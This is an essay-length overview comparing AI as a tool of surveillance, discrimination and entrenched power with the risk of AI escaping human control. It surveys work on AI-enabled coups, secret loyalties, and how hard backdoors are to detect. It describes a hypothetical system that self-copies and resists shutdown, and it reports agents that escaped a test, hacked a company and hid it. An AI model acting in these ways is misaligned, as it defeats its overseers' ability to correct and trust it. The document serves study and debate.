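# AI as a tool of oppression: surveillance, discrimination and entrenched power compared with loss of control

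## What the risk is and how it differs from AI escaping control

Artificial intelligence (AI) becomes a tool of oppression when governments, companies or other powerful groups use it to watch people, discriminate against them or keep power over them. Writers on AI risk often compare this danger with that of AI systems escaping human control altogether. Both could do enormous harm, but they come about in nearly opposite ways, as two invented cases show.

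In one, an interior ministry gives an AI system the country's social media posts, phone records and camera footage and asks for the people most likely to organise protests. The system returns an accurate, ranked list of ten thousand names, with reasons. Within a month, many of the people near the top have lost their jobs or their passports.

In the other, a company runs an AI system that writes its software and manages its data centres. Training has left the system with a goal that nobody at the company intended or noticed. It copies itself to outside servers, hides this from the engineers, and keeps running after they try to shut it down. An interior ministry would be as helpless against it as anyone else.

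### Obedient AI and misaligned AI

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, call an AI system aligned, in a narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. The ministry's system is aligned by this definition, but the company's is misaligned because it pursues goals that its designers and users did not intend.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see a risk of catastrophe from future AI far more capable than people, whether or not it is aligned. A misaligned system strong enough to overpower humanity might well do so, since power helps with almost any goal. An aligned one would give that power to whoever gives it orders, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that anyone deserves that much trust. A would-be dictator needs an aligned system, because one that ignores instructions cannot carry out a plan. So more reliable obedience, the obvious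 remedy for the company's trouble, would not help the people on the ministry's list and could make their position worse. The two researchers first call this a dilemma but conclude that it is a tradeoff, which varies with the context and the alignment technique. They think some techniques could, in principle, reduce the risk of takeover without increasing the risk of misuse.

A system can therefore be "aligned" whoever's goals it serves, and whether or not those goals are good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, uses "misaligned" more loosely, for conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. In that sense, the ministry's system may be badly misaligned with society as a whole. The narrow meaning is more useful for comparing the two dangers, because the loose one covers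 both.

The same review uses "loss of control" to mean AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control", with no clear way to get control back. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, prefer a wider definition, in which control is the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense is relative to a person or group, so the ministry is in control while the people on its list have lost control of their own lives. That seems a fair description of what oppression does to people. But this definition, too, covers both oppression and AI escaping control, and most of the debate is about the narrower case where AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them.

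The two risks may be hard to separate in practice. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) classify risks by who or what is mainly responsible: people who misuse AI, AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, or interactions that no one intended. They place concentration of power in the last group because the owners of AI can gain power without anyone planning it. They also expect most real cases to mix these causes. For instance, someone might deliberately instruct an AI system to undermine human control. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career advice group 80,000 Hours, an AI system could seize power by some of the same routes as a person in command of AI.

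### How AI systems classify, read and act

Older software followed rules that programmers wrote out. Most current AI uses machine learning, in which a program extracts patterns from examples. To build a system that recognises faces, developers take a neural network, a set of simple calculating units arranged in layers, and show it many photographs labelled with the right answers. Every connection between units has a strength, or weight. When the network gets an answer wrong, the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the early layers respond to edges and simple shapes, and the deeper ones to whole faces, though nobody programmed them to.

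The same method can be used to sort people. A network trained on past benefit claims, each labelled honest or fraudulent, learns which combinations of age, address and income went with fraud. It then produces a score for each new claimant, and an official decides how high a score should trigger an investigation. Lowering that threshold catches more fraud but raises the false positive rate, the share of honest claimants who are wrongly flagged. The labels matter as much as the threshold. If investigators used to look hardest at one neighbourhood, they found more fraud there, and the network will give claimants from that neighbourhood higher scores even if they cheat no more than others.

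A language model is a neural network that developers train on huge amounts of text and then refine, partly by rewarding the answers that people prefer. It takes instructions in ordinary words, whereas a classifier of the kind just described needs labelled examples for each new task. It can summarise a file, translate a message or pick out the critical remarks in a thousand conversations. This matters for surveillance because the number of officers available to read letters and listen to calls used to limit what a secret police could do.

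An AI agent is a model connected to tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer, so it can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. An agent could open files, cross-check addresses and draft arrest warrants. Agents also make misalignment more dangerous, because a system that acts can do more harm with a wrong goal than one that only answers questions.

Wrong goals can arise without any bad intent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot and ignored the coin. The training target was right, but the agent learned the wrong goal from it. In another experiment, the target itself was flawed. People rated the answers that AI systems gave, and the systems learned to persuade the raters more often without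 getting more answers right. Both results show how a system can pass its training and still pursue a goal other than the intended one, though neither amounts to an escape from control.

### Surveillance, discrimination and entrenchment

Surveillance is the systematic gathering and use of information about people to influence or control what they do. Discrimination is treating people worse because of the group they belong to, and it includes rules that look neutral but disadvantage one group without good reason. Entrenchment means that a ruler, group or social order becomes much harder to remove or reform. Its extreme form is lock-in, in which a political order or set of values lasts indefinitely.

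Surveillance, discrimination and entrenched power often occur together, but each can occur without the others. Number-plate cameras record every passing car, whoever is driving, and the government that paid for them can still lose the next election. A bank's lending model may reject too many applicants from one ethnic group without anyone at the bank intending it, even if it uses only data from the application form and nobody gains political power. A ruling party can entrench itself without surveillance by packing the courts and redrawing constituencies. AI might also entrench rulers indirectly, without surveillance. 80,000 Hours suggests that governments look after their citizens partly because they need productive workers and taxpayers, and that automation could remove that need.

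These harms can also occur in democracies. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) distinguish authoritarian practices from authoritarian regimes. They traced six AI systems from conception to use in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ greatly between types of regime, but found them in both democracies and autocracies, in varying combinations. These features included administrative data that the authorities repurposed for law enforcement or political punishment, and human checks that failed because users did not comply with them. Because the researchers chose systems already known for surveillance, predictive policing or control of information, the study is evidence that this can happen in a democracy but provides little evidence of how often it does.

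Two of their terms help show where one harm turns into another. Boundary control, which is close to deliberate discrimination, means drawing categories that deny particular groups, especially minorities, their rights and a part in politics. Accountability erosion is the removal or weakening of oversight, and it is probably the main path from surveillance to entrenched power. A government that watches its citizens can still be removed as long as journalists, courts and opposition parties can do their work. The *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in October 2026, describes a "chilling effect" in which fear of reprisal spreads from the people under watch to whole communities. If that fear silences enough critics, elections may continue without offering voters much choice.

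### Why permanent oppression belongs beside extinction

Most oppression ends, but oppression that became permanent can be compared with extinction. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction would destroy that potential, and so would a collapse from which civilisation never recovered. So would what Ord calls an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but in a terrible form that no one can change.

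An EA Forum entry on Ord's scheme divides such dystopias by whether none, some, or most or all of the people living under them want them. Permanent dictatorship is the middle sort, an enforced dystopia, because at least the rulers want it. Ord described it to the interviewer Andy Fitch as "a world in chains". Earlier, in EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord (2018)*, he gave the example of a Nazi empire that lasted a thousand years and then perhaps a million. He was not sure the Nazis could have managed this with the technology of their day, but thought that more advanced surveillance, among other things, might make it possible.

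"Potential" turns out to be a slippery word. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, imagines a global dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of overthrow. The best future remains possible, so on a literal reading humanity has lost no potential, and yet something dreadful has plainly happened. Greaves therefore works with expected value, the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. In simplified notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

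E(now) − E(C) > α × [E(now) − E(X)]

Here E(now) is the expected value of the future before the event, E(C) is its expected value if C happens, and E(X) is its expected value if humanity immediately and painlessly goes extinct. The symbol α stands for a large fraction, for which Greaves mentions 90 per cent but also considers 50 per cent reasonable.

In a made-up example, the future as it stands is worth 100, extinction 0, and a permanent dictatorship 5. If the chance of escape back to 100 is 1 per cent, the expected value after the takeover is about 6. That is a loss of 94, so the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe at either threshold. If the chance of escape is 30 per cent, the loss is about 67, which meets only the lower threshold. At 60 per cent, the loss is 38 and meets neither. The quality of life under the regime also matters. If a permanent dictatorship is worth 20 instead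 of 5, the loss is 80 even with no chance of escape, which is below the 90 per cent threshold.

Much therefore depends on whether people could ever escape the regime, and they might not know. In another of Greaves's examples, a resistance movement remains hopeful while only the dictator's inner circle knows that AI has made the regime impossible to overthrow. Greaves would date the catastrophe to the takeover, and treat any later discovery that the regime is permanent only as evidence that the catastrophe had already happened.

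The formula also assumes that extinction would be extremely bad. Some views in population ethics, the study of how to value the existence of future people, cast doubt on this. Greaves points out that people who hold these views would probably still regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe, and some might consider it worse than extinction.

Not every AI-equipped tyranny would be an existential catastrophe. Grey and Segerie class authoritarian control over hundreds of millions of people as a catastrophe from which humanity could eventually recover. They reserve the level above that for a stable regime that no one can remove. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly argues that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts such an outcome should explain how the power becomes harmful and why the means of correcting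 it fail.

### Three positions and the questions between them

People who worry most about entrenched power think AI could let a small group rule everyone else, perhaps for good. 80,000 Hours counts this among the world's most pressing problems. One route to it is an AI-enabled coup, in which AI systems do work that once needed many human supporters. People who put present harms first think AI already harms the public and that talk of existential risk diverts attention from this. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) attributes this view to advocates of "responsible development", and Privacy International provides evidence for it about surveillance. People who most fear loss of control think misaligned systems are the greater danger. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks no one can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system, and *Preparing for the Intelligence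 Explosion* (2025) finds reasonable arguments that AI takeover is the default outcome unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it.

The two groups overlap. 80,000 Hours puts AI takeover at the top of its list, and Ord, who did much to draw attention to the risk of permanent totalitarianism, said in 2018 that AI was probably the biggest existential risk, mainly because people might lose control of it.

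What keeps the positions apart may be less a matter of values than it first appears. Koçak and colleagues used language models to compare the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview series. On existential risk, about two-thirds of the root disagreements between optimists and pessimists concerned causes or forecasts, and only 11 per cent concerned values. Podcast guests are a narrow sample, and optimists against pessimists is a different contest from this one. Values probably count for more when the choice lies between people who suffer now and a larger number who might suffer later. Still, most of the questions that divide the three positions are about how the world works:

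- How much harm have surveillance and discriminatory AI done so far, and to whom?
- Does surveillance keep governments in power, or do governments that were secure anyway buy more of it?
- Could rule with AI behind it last indefinitely, when every earlier dictatorship has faced the deaths of its leaders, splits among its supporters and the threat of defeat from outside?
- Which is more likely, and which would be worse: permanent oppression, or loss of control, whether sudden or by gradual disempowerment, as institutions come to depend on AI instead of on people?
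- Do measures against one danger worsen the other? Keeping advanced AI in a few well-guarded hands might make an escape less likely, and it would also settle who holds the power.

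## The case that AI could make oppressive rule permanent

People who fear permanent oppression usually start from an old observation about dictators, which is that none of them has ever ruled alone. Somebody has to make the arrests, guard the prisons, keep the files and collect the taxes. The argument about AI builds on this in four steps:

1. Rulers need many other people to carry out their orders, above all soldiers, police and officials.
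2. Those people can refuse, stall, leak or change sides, and rulers who know this hold back.
3. AI systems could do the same work, and would do it for whoever controls them.
4. A ruler with such systems could therefore treat the population worse than one who depends on people, and would be harder to remove.

If this is right, a historical limit on repression would weaken. Whether rule without that limit could last indefinitely is a further question.

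### What people can withhold from a ruler

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), an analysis of how people could lose influence as AI replaces them, describes two ways soldiers and police restrain a government. They can overthrow a government that treats them too badly or harms the part of the population they come from, or stand aside while someone else overthrows it. They can also choose, individually or as whole organisations, which orders to follow.

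*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites a well-known case from October 1973, when President Richard Nixon ordered the attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead. His deputy also refused, and the third official in line carried out the order. The prosecutor still lost his job, but the refusals turned his dismissal into a national scandal, and Nixon left office within ten months.

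Refusing an order is safer when others refuse too. According to *The Law of Constitutional Capture*, officials follow the rules about who holds authority because they expect other officials to do the same. Mutiny probably works similarly. A captain who alone refuses to fire on a crowd goes to prison, but if the whole army refuses, the government may fall.

For this reason a ruler might not have to automate everything. Suppose a ruler needs 6,000 obedient troops, out of a garrison of 10,000, to hold the capital. If more than 4,000 refuse, the ruler loses the city. If armed machines could do the work of 5,000 soldiers, the ruler would need only 1,000 troops and could hold the city even if 9,000 refused. Soldiers who realize this have less reason to think that refusing will achieve anything. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that revolution, the population's last resort, would also become harder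 if the state could predict unrest and stop it early.

The argument depends most on the claim that people's ability to refuse orders restrains rulers. If soldiers and police always obeyed, replacing them with AI might save money but would make no ruler more secure. History supports the claim only in part. The Khmer Rouge, which 80,000 Hours cites as an example of unchecked power, found enough people to murder a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. Human reluctance is evidently a poor guard against atrocity, but it is probably better at preventing rulers from staying in office, because a regime can collapse within days once its army refuses to defend it. A ruler whom nobody could remove might even repress people less, having no rivals to fear. 80,000 Hours mentions this argument but does not find it very convincing, because such a ruler could still act out of spite or fanaticism.

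Replacing people with machines is the least certain step. No government has yet done this with its army or police force. Davidson and colleagues, writing in April 2025, had in mind AI far more advanced than any that existed then, including robots that can fully replace soldiers. They quote a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but they add that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task. With language models, a regime could probably do without many of its censors and clerks long before it could do without riot police.

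*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts instead that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. Such states rely on threats to enforce obedience, but they cannot discipline a language model by jailing it or frightening it into a confession. If AI also makes workers redundant, these states will face a growing number of disaffected citizens.

This is a fair point about systems that have gone wrong. But rulers threaten soldiers because soldiers have interests of their own, and a system that reliably did what its owner wanted would need no threats. So the objection depends on whether training can make AI that reliable. The redundant citizens would have more to be angry about but less bargaining power, because without jobs they couldn't threaten to strike.

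80,000 Hours raises a related doubt: leaders who suspect that AI is misaligned may not dare to use it to seek power, because it might turn on them. That would restrain a careful leader. But a dictator already depends on generals who might turn on him, so he may use AI if he thinks it is the smaller risk. Leaders might also trust a misaligned AI by mistake. Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which plotters carry out a successful coup without realising that their AI systems are misaligned, and the systems then take power for themselves.

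### Amodei's four tools

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei argues that autocracies today are constrained because they need people to carry out their orders, and people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. Autocracies with powerful AI, he argues, would not have this constraint. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and sells the kind of technology he is writing about.

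Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it might be only a year or two away, though possibly much further. AI has since proved unsolved mathematical theorems, one of the abilities on his list.

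Amodei names four ways in which such a system could help to create, entrench or extend autocracy. One is through fully autonomous weapons. Millions of armed drones directed by AI could defeat other armies and suppress dissent at home by following every citizen. He accepts that democracies need drones for their defence, as Ukraine does, but says his main fear is that a handful of people could command such a force without needing anyone else to cooperate.

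Surveillance is the tool closest to present practice. Powerful AI could read and make sense of all the world's electronic communications, and might identify people who disagree with the government even if they have never said so. According to Amodei, it would probably be constitutional for the US government to record every conversation held in public. Until now the recordings would have been of little use, because nobody could have sorted through them. This shortage of labour protected people more than the law did, and Sania and colleagues note that existing AI systems already ease it.

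The case that AI propaganda could make oppressive rule permanent is weaker. Amodei expects that an AI system that got to know someone over years could shape all their opinions, and that an unscrupulous leader could use such systems to brainwash many people, perhaps most. He cites users of today's chatbots who have developed delusions or romantic attachments. These cases show that some people are very susceptible, but not that most are. 80,000 Hours is more cautious and allows that people's defences against persuasion may already be quite good.

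The last tool is strategic advice from a "virtual Bismarck", an AI that would plan diplomacy, military strategy and the best use of the other three tools. It is hard to know how useful this would be. Davidson and colleagues, who also worry about it, say it is unclear how large an advantage AI would have over people in politics and strategy.

Amodei then ranks the actors he fears, in order of severity:

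1. The Chinese Communist Party. China is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. He thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may even be the default outcome there.
2. Democracies with advanced AI. They have safeguards against turning the army and intelligence services on their own people, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might get round them.
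3. Non-democratic countries with large data centres. Most cannot build leading models, but they could seize the data centres on their soil and run models there.
4. AI companies, which control the models and the expertise and have daily contact with many millions of users. They lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

Unlike Amodei, Davidson and colleagues name the leaders of AI projects, along with heads of state and military officials, as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. The two lists differ partly because they cover different risks. A party that already governs without opposition does not need a coup, and its easiest course is to entrench itself, whereas the head of a company would first have to seize a state. Still, Amodei has a commercial interest in his ranking, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, though it counts in his favour that he includes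 his own industry.

Amodei also considers whether the danger is smaller than he fears because nuclear weapons might deter a country from conquering others with AI. He replies that powerful AI might find ways to undermine the deterrent, for instance by locating missile submarines. He admits that this may prove impossible, but says the stakes are too high to take the chance. His better reply is that a takeover that relied on surveillance and propaganda might never produce a clear moment at which a nuclear threat made sense. Nuclear weapons also do nothing to protect people from their own government.

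The other reason for hope is that every tool may have a countermeasure, such as drones to fight drones, better computer security, and ways to make people resistant to propaganda. Amodei answers that these will work only if the defenders have comparably powerful AI. He worries that they may not, because each generation of AI helps build the next, so whoever is ahead could steadily widen their lead. He adds that even if several countries kept pace with one another, each could still repress its own people, as the three rival empires do in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

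That last point holds even if no country ever gains a runaway lead. It assumes that citizens have no powerful AI of their own, but 80,000 Hours thinks competition between companies could give ordinary consumers ever smarter models. Even with those models, though, dissidents would still have no data centres or drones.

### Coups that need few people

Amodei is mainly concerned with governments that already hold power. Davidson and colleagues ask how a small group or one person could use AI to take power, even in an established democracy. They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

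Their estimate of how much goes as follows. By 2030 the largest AI company might have enough chips to perform about 10²³ arithmetic operations a second. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI got as much thinking out of each operation as a brain does, the number of copies that the company could run would lie between

10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁶ and 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10¹⁰

or between one million and ten billion. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, against about 1,800 for an American worker, which multiplies the workforce by nearly five. Davidson and colleagues find the upper end more plausible. A range this wide does not inspire much confidence, but even the bottom of it, about five million full-time workers, equals a quarter of the 20 million or so who do research and development worldwide.

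An office-holder with such a workforce might no longer need willing subordinates. Davidson and colleagues use the term "singular loyalty" for AI systems that follow the orders of one person or a small group. Such systems remove the check that subordinates provide when they can refuse orders. This can happen without a plot. In one of their invented scenarios, an army buys robots to replace soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out illegal orders. The ambiguity is hard to remove because heads of state have legitimate authority, and people disagree about what the law requires in a constitutional crisis.

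Armies may well be too careful to buy such robots. Davidson and colleagues also expect caution, but think competition between countries could override it. Their argument is persuasive during a war or when one is approaching, but less so in peacetime, when officers have good reason to oppose being replaced.

Perhaps developers could teach AI to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately. Anthropic says it is trying to. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says that accepting human oversight does not mean "blind obedience, including towards Anthropic". It says the model should refuse to help with illegitimate concentrations of power even if the request comes from Anthropic, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful demonstrators. Belshaw highlights the comparison on the blog Open Thinkering.

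Such training could block some attempts, but Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that the models may not always behave as intended and that some specialised models do not fully fit the document. A more serious problem is that what a model will do or refuse to do depends on the few people who direct its training, whereas an army has thousands of soldiers whose consciences no ruler chose. A government that trained its own model could leave the refusals out.

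Laws and inspections might prevent anyone from openly building AI that serves one person. But a developer could still build systems that appear to serve an institution while covertly advancing someone else's interests. Davidson and colleagues call this a secret loyalty, and inspections would not catch it. The head of an AI company would be best placed to create one, especially once AI had replaced the engineers who might have noticed. Systems with a secret loyalty could then help build it into their successors, until ministries and armies were unknowingly using AI that served someone else.

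In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to build secret loyalties into a prominent AI system unnoticed, because the known forms of deception were basic and easy to discover. But in a 2026 position paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues report that developers can already train proof-of-concept secret loyalties into models with publicly available weights. Auditors who can see only a model's inputs and outputs fail to detect them.

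Kwon and colleagues also mention a leading model, already in public use, that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That is disturbing, but it may not be a secret loyalty. The definition in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, by the research group Forethought, requires that somebody caused the loyalty intentionally, and the behaviour alone does not show this. Forethought also distinguishes loyalties that produce one fixed action after a narrow trigger from those that leave the model to judge when and how to act. A coup would probably need something close to the second kind, and success in building the first kind does not prove that anyone can build the second.

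Detection methods should also improve. Auditors can test a model's behaviour in many situations, examine its internal workings and search its training data. Davidson and colleagues counter that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting, or may not get enough access. Kwon and colleagues are more hopeful, because a secret loyalty has to favour somebody in particular, which gives investigators something specific to look for. Nobody yet knows whether detection would outpace concealment, but a legislature could at least settle how much access auditors get.

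Rivals are also a check, because a company or ministry cannot easily overpower a country if others have equally good AI and can see what it is doing. Exclusive access to the best systems would remove both this check and potential whistleblowers. Building a private army today is slow and visible because it takes so many people. Davidson and colleagues argue that a small group with AI might do it quickly and in secret. The group would not need to match all of a country's forces, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when they could keep the rest from intervening.

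The objection that capabilities may spread is strongest against this part of the case. 80,000 Hours concedes that AI might improve AI research only modestly, in which case no developer could keep a big lead. Suppose instead that automation makes progress ten times as fast, and that a rival automates its own research three months after the leader. The leader would then be ahead by two and a half years of progress at the old pace. No one knows whether that would be enough to seize a country before the rival caught up. Davidson and colleagues think that a single leading project would make coups much more likely, but that having several evenly matched companies would not make anyone safe, since executives and officials could still misuse their positions.

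They propose a range of safeguards and admit that a powerful leader could remove many of them. They reply that some would be hard for a leader to remove alone, such as the terms on which a company supplies AI to the government, and that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. The point about opportunity is stronger, because contract terms protect the public only while the company is free to refuse the government.

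### Wealth and public understanding

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the coup study, also wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration. In it, she treats power grabs as one of three routes to such concentration, alongside economic forces and "epistemic interference", the erosion of most people's ability to understand what is happening and act together in their own interests.

Her illustrative scenario combines them. In 2029 a fictional American company, Apex AI, automates AI research. Fearing China, the US government puts all American AI development under a secret council. Apex gets three of its nine seats and supplies its computer systems. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes to block a merger between Apex and another AI company, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped. By 2035 the executives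 of the two companies could take over openly but don't need to, because their systems filter almost all the advice and news anyone receives. Nobody in the story stages a coup, so it is hard to say when people should have resisted.

AI could concentrate power economically by replacing the workers that large undertakings need. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. Whoever runs something that large has to convince those people that the work is at least acceptable. A small group with AI workers could avoid this. Governments might also become less accountable if they came to live on taxes from AI companies. Davidson and colleagues compare this with the "resource curse", the same effect in governments that draw their income from natural resources instead of from taxpayers.

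In the extreme case, one country or company with a monopoly on advanced AI might outgrow the rest of the world. Some invented figures show what this would take. Suppose a country starts with a quarter of world output and grows by 30 per cent a year, while everyone else grows by 3 per cent. It reaches 99 per cent of world output after t years, where

(1/3) × (1.30 ÷ 1.03)ᵗ = 99

This gives a little over 24 years, or less than nine if the country's output doubled every year. Both figures assume that nobody else could copy, steal or buy the technology in that time. 80,000 Hours calls the economic routes quite speculative and notes that a monopoly might be temporary, which seems right. But a company could have more influence over a government than the voters do without owning nearly everything.

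Epistemic interference is the least studied route. Some of it would be deliberate, such as secrecy about what AI can do, or lobbying campaigns that AI tailors to each member of Congress. It might also happen without a plan. Events could move too fast for people without the best AI to follow, and AI advisers might favour the companies that built them because nobody had thought carefully about how their training would skew them. Hadshar doubts that such interference could concentrate power by itself, but it would make the other routes harder to block, because people cannot oppose what they do not know about.

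The experts whom 80,000 Hours consulted disagree about which of the three matters most. 80,000 Hours also presents the argument that institutions would adapt. On this view, voters, courts, journalists and most of today's rich and powerful stand to lose if a small group takes control, so they will try very hard to prevent it if they can tell what is happening. Hadshar answers that rapid progress and secrecy might keep them from finding out in time. She thinks extreme concentration of power is far from guaranteed, but likely enough to be very concerning.

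Much of this disagreement is about speed. In the slower of the two invented cases above, legislatures would have more than 24 years to tax the monopolist, break it up or help others compete. In the faster one, a country that votes every four years would hold two or perhaps three general elections before the contest was over.

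## The case that present harms should come first

Robot armies and secretly loyal models may never exist. Many researchers who study AI's effects on society think the harm AI already does should take priority, and some think talk of future catastrophe contributes to that harm.

The debate over whether AI's present harms should come first is older than ChatGPT. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a 2016 article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo as an early warning that misguided fears about AI could divert resources. The debate became a public dispute in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. More than 2,000 people signed the letter.

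Three days later, computer scientist Timnit Gebru, linguist Emily Bender and colleagues (2023) published *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, accusing the letter's backers of fearmongering and hype. "Stochastic Parrots" is the informal name of their 2021 paper on large language models. They objected above all to the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds". In their view, the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", so the builders should answer for them. They asked for laws that make companies disclose their training data and model designs.

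People who share this outlook usually call their field AI ethics, while those who worry about loss of control tend to work in AI safety. The two groups can be far apart. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, compares attending a conference on the threats of advanced AI to sitting through a service of someone else's faith. But some people work across the divide. According to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind signed the same 2023 statement on AI harms. The ethics side also doesn't reject safety as such. In November 2026 Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, distinguished real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction, and pointed to established methods of risk assessment.

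The position usually combines four claims: that present harms are certain while future ones are speculative, that present harms fall on people with little power, that talk of extinction diverts attention and money from these harms, and that such talk serves the companies building AI. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the rest.

### Certain and speculative harms

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender list wrongful arrests, an expanding "surveillance dragnet", deepfake pornography, and routine discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. These harms are already happening, so recognizing them requires no forecast. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* adds that researchers have studied such harms rigorously and proposed remedies, whereas the unknowns increase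 the further ahead we look. This is a practical advantage, because people can check whether a remedy for a present harm has worked.

Certainty that an effect exists doesn't settle how bad it is, though, or even whether it is a harm. Koçak and colleagues compared podcast guests' arguments about AI companions and found that values and definitions mattered more there than in the debate on existential risk. One guest did not dispute another's evidence that such companions reduce loneliness, but questioned whether comfort from an artificial partner was the right good to measure.

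The other half of the claim has held up less well. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argued that nobody had observed lethal misalignment and that current models lacked the properties that would make catastrophe plausible. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had escaped its control during a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used message boards they had built for themselves to coordinate the attack, and had tried to cover it up. The attack was far from an extinction event, but it is a real case of AI acting against its makers' wishes.

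Some critics also misjudged what AI would be able to do. Hanna and Bender wrote that language models cannot reason and dismissed reports that they could solve new problems, but AI has since proved open theorems. Bregman, who used to believe the critics, now thinks a decade of bad predictions is a reason to stop listening to them (*Yes, you should panic about AI*, 2026). That conclusion is too sweeping, because being wrong about theorems does not cast doubt on harms such as wrongful arrests. More capable AI would also be better at surveillance.

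Future harms may matter more than present ones even if they are speculative. The philosopher Huw Price makes this point in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to *Nature*'s 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. He asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. As his title suggests, the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before it deserves attention.

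Suppose one programme would certainly save 10,000 lives by correcting faulty medical software, and another would cut the chance of human extinction by one in 100,000. With eight billion people alive, the second would save 80,000 lives on average. But if the true reduction is one in ten million, it would save only 800. Nobody can measure probabilities that small, so neither side can settle the dispute with this calculation, though it does show that a speculative risk is not necessarily negligible.

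A permanent dictatorship run with AI is also a forecast, though people who make this part of the argument seldom mention it. Anyone who sets aside the risk of AI escaping human control because it is speculative should, to be consistent, also set aside most of what Amodei and Davidson and colleagues fear.

### Who bears the harm

Gebru and colleagues point to immigrants facing "digital border walls", workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems, artists whose work companies have taken, and gig workers struggling to pay their bills. Hanna and Bender add the poor, and Black and Indigenous families under intensified policing. Some of these people, including Hollywood's writers and actors, were organised well enough to strike, but most cannot easily hire a lawyer or lobby a minister, which is a good reason to give the harms they suffer extra weight.

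*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* extends the complaint to whole regions, criticising wealthy parties in the global North for "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It also finds the usual focus on immediate harms inadequate for the global South, so shifting attention from the future to the present would not by itself resolve its criticism.

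None of this clearly shows that present harms should come *first*. Extinction would kill the gig workers along with everyone else, and people not yet born have no political power. Gebru told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that she had asked Elon Musk in 2015 why he feared AI more than climate change. Musk answered that climate change would not kill every human, but that AI could. Gebru thinks billionaires worry about such things because they are too privileged to imagine anything else threatening them. This may well explain their interest, but it has no bearing on how likely the danger is.

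The point is stronger when it concerns who decides. *Nature*'s editors complained that doomsday talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Gebru and colleagues want the people most affected to have a say, and would deny one to "unelected tech leaders" and academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money. This is an argument about procedure, and the people it would bring in might decide they want protection from both dangers.

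### Whether talk of extinction diverts attention

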